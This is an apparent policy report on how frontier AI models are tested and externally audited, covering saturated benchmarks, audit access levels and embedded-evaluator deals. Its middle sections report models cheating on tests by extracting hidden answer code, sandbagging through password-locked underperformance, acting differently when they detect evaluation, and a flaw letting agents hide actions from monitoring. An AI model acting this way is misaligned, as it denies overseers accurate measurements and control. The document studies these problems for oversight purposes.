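A test also stops being informative when a model can do nearly everything in it. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. AISI's hacking suite has six tasks of eight hours or more, and in May AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. AISI therefore keeps the limit, partly so that it can still compare models, and acknowledges that the resulting time horizons are too short.

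A perfect score on six tasks doesn't establish how reliable a model is or how long a task it can solve. If the six are a random sample of hacking tasks of that length, the model could still fail up to 39% of such tasks, at 95% confidence (0.61⁶ is about 0.05). It might also be able to solve tasks ten times as long. The next model could be far more dangerous and get the same score. The human times are also less reliable for long tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR more often has to estimate the human time for these tasks instead of measuring it.

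Evaluators can build harder tasks, but a single attempt at a 16-hour task takes a person two working days, and evaluators must time several people to get a reliable estimate of how long it takes humans. They can save some of this effort by basing tasks on existing work. In MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI, models rebuild existing computer programs from scratch. AISI describes a recent model that used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode to make progress on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

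Evaluators can also use a few demanding tasks and study the results closely. METR (2026) did this before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, using five tasks, including a budget-limited contest in AI research and a test of conceptual reasoning. Five tasks are too few for a precise measurement, but a more precise test is of little use if every new model gets full marks on it.

### Cheating

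METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's 50% horizon then depended heavily on how it scored such runs:

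| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Counting a cheating run as a failure treats the model as unable to do the task, when it may only have found an easier way, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks on which the estimate depends.

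Cheating can also be evidence of the ability that evaluators want to measure. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a model that found a benchmark's answer key using the kind of reasoning the benchmark was designed to test. This is a particular problem for cyber thresholds, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown some hacking skill.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had given it. The conclusion may well be right, but it was no longer based mainly on METR's own measurement.

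Evaluators can repair the faulty tasks and run them again, but they may not have time before a release. Until the tasks are fixed, they can publish the result under each scoring rule, as METR did. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so clearer instructions may help.

### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

A model might recognize a test and deliberately score low, which is more troubling than cheating to score high.

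Evaluation awareness does not by itself lead to sandbagging, since a model can recognize a test and still do its best. Awareness is a more direct problem for tests of how a model tends to behave, because a model may behave better when it appears to be observed.

The easiest way to measure awareness is to count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Evaluation Differential* notes that Anthropic reported a rate of about 9% for the newer Claude Opus 4.7 in one evaluation. These figures come from different tests, so the lower rate for Opus 4.7 does not show that awareness has fallen.

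A model's written reasoning may also leave out much of its awareness of being tested. Li and colleagues therefore asked 12 models directly, having each judge which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). Given one random transcript of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The weakest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, would do so about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested from each company did better than that company's other models.

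These numbers depend on the method. A poor choice of questions lowered a model's result by up to 8 points, and every judge rated real conversations with Claude as more natural than those with other companies' models. Li and colleagues also did not measure how often models consider, unprompted, whether they are being tested, which is harder than recognizing a test when asked.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites conflicting results on how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. In one study, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being in a test changed how often it took covert actions. In another, a similar intervention had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

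In August 2026, Transluce tested models by keeping the tasks the same and changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the person seemed to work for an AI company, Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognized the person, but newer ones don't.

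Some evaluators already treat a model's awareness of being tested as a reason to distrust their results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was aligned, meaning whether it pursued the aims its developers intended. The evaluator considered its tests unreliable because the model so often mentioned being in a test.

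Evaluators can look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in a model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that when METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had another AI system review the model's reasoning, which helped it conclude that sandbagging was unlikely. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether anything might have made the results misleading. But reviewing reasoning only works while models write down what they are doing. For that reason, METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. It warned that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehavior, because they might have learned to hide it.

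Krywko also spoke to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that sampling real use does not let anyone anticipate new problems. His objection is strong for dangerous capabilities, because the first real use of one might be an attack.

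### Studies with planted sandbagging

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organization FAR.AI, tested whether auditors could catch a sandbagging model. One team prepared five models and trained two to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the organizers confirm that these models still had the ability. The other three performed normally. The team also gave some models odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the auditors. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity.

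The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers. They then had another 80 hours, during which they could also train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, fewer than the 2.5 they would have averaged by tossing a coin.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagger. It also improved some of the harmless models, so the auditors could not use the improvement as proof of sandbagging. But a developer comparing a model with a threshold mainly needs to know what the model can do, not why it did badly at first. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training a model on examples of the test's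 own tasks before relying on the result.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for the same remedy. If a model can tell when to conceal an ability, in some cases no test of the unchanged model can expose that ability. Training changes the model, which may then no longer conceal it.

Sandbagging could be harder or easier to counter in practice than the experiment suggests. Sandbagging that depends on a password may be easier to remove than sandbagging that a model adopts in pursuit of some goal. But the first team trained the underperformance directly into the models, so their written reasoning did not reveal it, whereas a model that reasons about its strategy might be easier to catch. The experiment was also limited to models derived from the same open-weight model and to tests with clear correct answers.

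Auditors did better in an earlier game, in which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. Three of the four teams found it, and the team that failed had no access to the model's parameters or training data. But that game had no harmless decoys, so the auditors could not make the most common mistake in the later game. Both studies are too small to give a detection rate that a real auditor could rely on.

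### Results that go out of date

Even a correct result becomes outdated as the developer improves its models. If time horizons double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(g/d) in the g months between tests. AISI calculated from METR's data that time horizons have doubled about every four months since late 2024. At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests six months apart.

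To act before a model becomes dangerous, a developer has to set its threshold for responding at the dangerous level divided by this factor. Suppose the danger began at a horizon of 40 hours and the next test was six months away. The developer would need to respond at about 14 hours. If the safeguards then took three months to build, the period would be nine months, and the developer would need to respond at about 8 hours.

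How large the margin should be depends on the doubling time, which keeps changing. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend. The table shows how much this length would grow between tests at each rate.

| Gap between tests | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 4 months |
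|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times | 8 times |

A developer that chose its margin in November 2025 would have allowed for too little growth. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, she considered her forecasts much too conservative.

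These margins cover only growth between tests, and errors in the test can be larger. The upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, more than five times the central estimate.

METR has used a margin of this kind. When it tested GPT-5, it also considered whether further incremental development of similar models would be dangerous, and judged this unlikely. METR could then treat GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, as a low-risk improvement, because OpenAI had made no changes to its design or training that seemed critical to the risk. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding come with an explicit list of such assumptions and lapse when one of them no longer holds.

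A test just before release can also come too late, because the company's own staff may have been using the model for some time. During this internal deployment, someone could steal the model, or the model could speed up the development of its successor. METR had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and one of the two questions it tried to answer was whether AI had already dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic during the model's development. If it had, METR could only have found out afterwards.

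*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses a longer study of Anthropic that METR published in November. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argues that the acceleration is visible only when unreleased models are included. Cotra read the study as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Her reading is open to dispute, but an evaluator who saw only released models could not have determined whether it was right.

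Developers should test a model before many employees can use it, and again as training continues. A time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, so developers would have to use quicker tests for frequent checks and save the slow ones for large changes or surprising results.

### When a test overstates the danger

Tests can also raise false alarms, usually because they leave out something that would stop a real attacker. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenses, though it is now adding them. Written biology tests still don't measure hands-on skill.

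Tests of AI research ability tend to leave out the messiness of real projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its AI agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. METR's time-horizon formula predicts higher rates, about 69% for three-hour tasks and 59% for six-hour tasks, even with the lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (11.3 hours) and the slope of Claude Opus 4.5's curve. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand over and the agents may not use the same model, but it supports Naam's argument that benchmark horizons exaggerate what models can do in practice. Results also varied by type of work, with the agents succeeding in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but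 only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

Because tests can err in both directions, a developer has to decide how much evidence should trigger a response. Precautionary thresholds trigger a response well before the danger is certain, on the grounds that a missed danger could cost far more than a needless delay. Suppose a delay costs $1 billion and the disaster it might prevent costs $200 billion, a figure in line with OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If a dangerous model would certainly cause the disaster and the delay would certainly prevent it, the delay is worthwhile on average whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 0.5%. No current test can reduce the probability of missing a danger to that level for a model near the threshold.

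The first objection to delay is that the calculation depends on uncertain assumptions. If only one dangerous model in 20 would lead to the disaster, the break-even probability rises to 10%, and nobody knows the true proportion. Anyone can justify any delay by assuming a large enough disaster. Delay may also increase the risk it is meant to reduce, because defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws in their software. And if every new model sets off a false alarm, staff will learn to ignore alarms, and managers will have a good excuse to raise the thresholds.

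Much of this disagreement is about how developers should respond to a warning. Weak evidence can justify repeating a test with better elicitation, limiting access for a few weeks or improving security against theft, because these steps cost much less than stopping development, which needs a stronger case. Publishing a model's parameters calls for the most caution, because the developer cannot withdraw them if a later test finds a dangerous capability that the first one missed.

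## What can outside auditors see, and what may they publish?

When a developer reports that its model is below a cyber threshold, it is claiming that the model scored poorly on the tests, that the model did not deliberately underperform, that customers will get the same version, and that managers followed the company's own rules in approving the release. An auditor needs a different kind of access to check each claim, and others outside the company can learn the results only if the auditor has permission to publish them.

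### What each kind of access can verify

With black-box access, evaluators send requests to the model and see only its answers. If a filter blocks an answer, they cannot tell whether the model could have given a useful one.

Auditors need a version of the model without safeguards to find out what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed. Brundage and colleagues consider such versions necessary for estimating the upper limit of a system's risks. Testing the model with and without its filters also shows how much of the protection comes from the filters, which would not stop a thief who copied the model and ran it elsewhere.

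OpenAI has given outside teams early checkpoints, or unfinished versions, of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Early access leaves time to fix problems, but the company may train the model further before release, so the released version may differ from the one tested. At their second assurance level, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to develop statistical signatures of a model's behavior so they can confirm that the version in use is the one they tested.

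Evaluators see more if they can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, or examine its internal activity. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines white-box access as access to the model's parameters, architecture, training data and development documents. Grey-box access, between black-box and white-box, gives a limited view of the internals. Both grey-box and white-box access help auditors check for sandbagging, especially if the auditors may also train the model. Training restored the hidden abilities in Taylor and colleagues' experiment. The terms are not yet standard. Hurel and colleagues count a model's logits, the scores it gives to possible next words, as grey-box information, while Brundage and colleagues include them in their lowest level of access, alongside black-box access.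 Readers therefore learn little from a company's announcement of "grey-box" testing unless it lists what the evaluators could see.

To check a developer's claim that training gave a model no reason to deceive its overseers, an evaluator has to look at the training data, the behavior that training rewarded and the changes staff made during training. Checking claims about a company's internal safeguards may require access to its code. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, had such access when they each sent one researcher to OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that AI agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. Evaluators who could only send requests to a public model would have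 had little chance of finding that one.

Documents and interviews are the main evidence about decisions. When METR assessed part of an Anthropic risk report for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it had access to five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Documents show what the policy was and what staff wrote down, while interviews can show whether people followed the policy and can alert an auditor to a system that no document mentions.

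An auditor can get all of this right for one model and still publish a report that misleads readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four versions. The auditor may examine the best-behaved model while staff use a riskier one internally. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the test. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, for example when software links many harmless-looking requests into an attack. Finally, the public product may be secure while the servers that store the model are not.

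### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit supports, not how safe a company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. At higher levels, auditors take less on the company's word because they see more for themselves. The table lists the requirements for each level, along with the paper's very uncertain cost estimates and its January 2026 assessment of when each level would be practical.

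| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can use | What they still take on trust | Practical when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some documents and interviews | Most of what the company says | Already |
| 2: moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Some view of internals; samples of training logs; decision records; staff from several teams | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
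| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | That nobody has found a way to cheat that the designers did not foresee | Possibly late 2027 |

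After a level 1 audit of the cyber model, the auditor might report finding no evidence in three weeks of testing that the model could reliably help with new kinds of attack. The auditor would not know whether better elicitation would have changed the result, or whether the company had a stronger model it did not mention. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks the records of the release decision. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but a company that set out to hide something could probably still do so.

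The higher levels differ from the lower ones mainly in ruling out fraud as well as error. To rule out fraud, an auditor has to know the company has no hidden model, which is much harder than examining the models it has been shown. Brundage and colleagues' main tool for this is compute accounting, which compares the computing power a company owns with the uses it reports. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips and the auditor checks a period of 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. If 5% of that is unexplained, the gap is 450,000 chip-days, equal to 5,000 chips running for the whole period. The auditor can't tell from the total whether the gap reflects poor record-keeping or a secret training run. The accounts therefore have to be accurate to within the size of the smallest training run that would matter, and the auditor needs proof that nobody altered them.

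Brundage and colleagues consider level 3 very difficult now and level 4 infeasible, partly because the tools for such proof are immature. They want cryptographic records that show which computation produced which model. For level 4, they also want chips that can attest to what they have run, and destructive testing of sample chips to detect tampering. Level 3 also requires institutions that don't exist yet, with several accredited auditors working for years, an oversight body that reads their unredacted reports, and someone other than the audited company paying for the audits. The dates in the table assume that large investments begin soon, so they are more like targets than forecasts.

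The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers. These levels seem reasonable for catching mistakes. But an audit matters most when a company has a bad result and a launch date, and the levels are less reassuring then because the company has its strongest reason to mislead the auditor.

### Why companies limit access

Every person who can see a model's internals is another person who could leak them. Hurel and colleagues, whose project for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, had Google's support, list seven security risks of outside evaluation:

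- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- discovery of ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that outlasts the work

The concern is not hypothetical. Brundage and colleagues cite at least two frontier AI companies that have already lost research secrets to theft.

Companies' reasons for keeping information private depend on the kind of information. Privacy law protects some user data, and Anthropic does not share customer data even with its closest outside evaluators. This matters little to an auditor testing whether a model can design a weapon, but an auditor estimating how often people misuse the model would need at least summaries of real conversations. Details of a safeguard may help an attacker get around it, and export controls can restrict which foreign nationals may see certain information.

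Trade secrets cause the most trouble because they are often directly relevant to risk. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But if an architecture let a model reason in a form people could not read, the model would be harder to monitor, and anyone evaluating the monitoring would want to know. This overlap between trade secrets and risk leads to disputes and redactions, a person familiar with earlier negotiations told Reuters, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

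Several designs can reduce the risk of leaks without keeping auditors out. The simplest is to have auditors work on the company's premises. During their pilot at OpenAI, the METR and Redwood researchers had an escort and used company devices that never left the building. Another design is the "clean team", borrowed from company mergers, in which a few people see the secrets and stay out of any work where they could exploit them. Anthropic's arrangement with METR has a similar feature, in that METR staff who work with the company on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees. Hurel and colleagues add ordinary security principles, such as giving each evaluator only the access the task requires and ending that access on a fixed date.

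A more ambitious design lets auditors run a test without either side seeing the other's secrets. The model and the test questions go into a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read, and only the result comes out. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on NVIDIA chips, though only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarize documents that are too sensitive to show, but the auditor would have to trust the AI that wrote the summary.

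These protections can conflict with each other. Brundage and colleagues recommend monitored company laptops for sensitive material, but they also want to keep the company from seeing the auditor's tests and preparing for them next time. A company that monitors the laptop may be able to see what the auditor is looking for. An enclave avoids this for automated tests, but auditors can't use one to interview staff. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records. This would at least give companies a reason to grant access.

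### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to some of its systems and staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Reuters later reported that both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, although Anthropic became more open as negotiations went on.

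Anthropic announced its arrangement on October 15, with three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR is in the top tier, where six of its staff have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk teams.

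Anthropic also said that outside evaluators of frontier models should have expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's own rules do not yet give SecureBio that freedom to publish, though Anthropic has offered to consider wider publication rights after the current review.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. Each has a defined task:

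- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A second METR project, on the company's monitoring, is agreed in preliminary form.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.
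- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help analyze training runs.

Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks much like contract work. The work may improve safety, but it gives the public less of an independent check than the other three projects do.

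The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR with OpenAI's terms for two of its assessors. The Transluce column is based on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The Apollo column uses Apollo's statement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, and details of staff contact from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

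| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools like those of Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data or legally privileged material; architecture only with internal approval | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring records, for four agreed claims | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw reasoning; selected tests and safety documents |
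| Staff contact | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, apart from the excluded categories | Pre-approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | A designated contact at OpenAI; the published terms mention no staff interviews |
| Duration | In place by October 15, 2026; CNA gives no end date | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
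| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavorable; Apollo may explain the effect | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce may say if this meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Right to publish | No company veto | Two reports; claims from staff conversations only with OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | Control over its own text, but no results on internal-only models |

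The attestation rule limits how Apollo can use interviews as evidence. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds other evidence, such as a log. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule has a fair purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumor. But unless the auditor has enough access to prove the point another way, the company decides when an uncomfortable statement from its own staff counts as evidence.

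Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its public report can include results only for released models. Internal models may be more capable than anything the public can use, so this rule keeps some of the most important evidence out of the public report. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, and Transluce can complain to it directly about access or redactions.

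By Brundage and colleagues' criteria, Anthropic's arrangement with METR has many features of level 2, including broad contact with staff and access to internal records. It falls short of level 3, which requires full access to every model and the authority to examine anything. OpenAI's pilots give similarly detailed access to some evidence, especially training records, but each covers only part of the company. An auditor who completed all four pilots might still not be able to tell whether OpenAI had followed its own framework.

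Even the broader arrangement relies on few people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams with decades of established practice. A bank also cannot ask its examiners to leave, which further weakens the comparison. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect.

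### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none could read the company's Slack messages, where an outsider might see what staff tell one another about a problem. She argued that a real employee would not be limited to approved coworkers and cut off from internal messages.

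OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, argued that the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models most important for checking key safety claims.

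Deep access to chosen evidence helps an auditor test a claim the company has already identified, and the training data promised to Apollo is more than most outside evaluators have ever seen. But an auditor who can examine only agreed subjects is unlikely to find a problem that nobody thought to list. METR has the most freedom of the four here, because it can set its own priorities within the training run it examines.

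The pilots are also only a first phase. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and approves of the choice of evaluators. However, he notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

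### The dismissals at OpenAI

Contact between OpenAI's staff and outside evaluators had become contentious before the pilots began. On October 8, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed the week before, published an open letter to the company's oversight bodies. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR while METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face.

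According to the researchers' posts, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces or summarizes, OpenAI gave them reasons but no details. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

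OpenAI gave a different account. In an October 9 statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter covered, and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. They did not publish the evidence, saying that the company generally keeps employment matters private. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the Wall Street Journal as reporting that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

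Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is correct. A company must be able to enforce rules on confidential information, or it could not safely let auditors in. But staff who do not know what they may tell an auditor will protect themselves by saying very little. Wang argued that everyone still at the company learned to do this from the dismissals. This effect does not depend on OpenAI's motives, and written rules on what staff may disclose would reduce it.

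Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. In October, OpenAI said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors, and in November it signed four, including METR. Korbak nevertheless described Altman's original pledge as "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak is a party to the dispute, but Von Arx made a similar complaint about the scope of access.

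On October 14, METR proposed remedies that NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* summarizes as private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. In a private interview, an employee could answer a question without a manager learning who said what. OpenAI's requirement that Apollo involve the company before talking to unapproved staff makes that kind of privacy harder.

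### What readers lose to redactions

METR published its 2026 reports under different terms. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR could assure readers that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Such a statement is almost as useful as the missing text, because it lets readers judge how far they can rely on the evidence they see.

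The terms of the summer pilot at OpenAI were stricter. The company received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it had in use. They had not verified the fixes, so the public has independent evidence only that the flaws existed.

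METR's November study of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research had the deepest access and the heaviest redactions. METR received data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with researchers. The study ran from August 12 to October 29 and was separate from the embedded team's work, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

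Data on the newest unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from the 1.7 times Anthropic had published to 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's speedup does not carry over to a whole company.

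Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz points out that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers know that METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months and that it had little confidence in this conclusion, but they cannot examine the reasons for either. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgment more than is ideal.

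McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what was driving the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. This argument is stronger here than for most trade secrets, because the evidence of danger is largely the same information that would be dangerous to release. But it supports withholding the evidence only from competitors and the public, not from a second qualified reviewer.

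Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and a redacted version to the public. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce partly follows this recommendation. After the pilot ends, which is due to happen in mid-January 2027, the Safety and Security Committee will be able to compare the complete findings with the published version. But the committee is part of the board of the foundation behind OpenAI, so the agreement does not guarantee that anyone independent of the company, other than Transluce, will see what OpenAI removed.

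## Who pays the auditors, and who checks their work?

Even an auditor with deep access and the right to publish may write a milder report than the evidence supports if it depends on the company it audits. Under the auditee-pays model, which is usual in other industries, a company chooses its auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next time.

### How dependence can bend a report

An auditor can favor a client without writing anything false. It can agree to a narrow scope, choose easy tests or describe a serious weakness as room for improvement. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may then mistake a positive finding about a few safeguards for an endorsement of the whole system. She also doubts the objectivity of auditors that helped design the safeguards they review. Her company sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter standards, but both problems are familiar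 from older kinds of audit.

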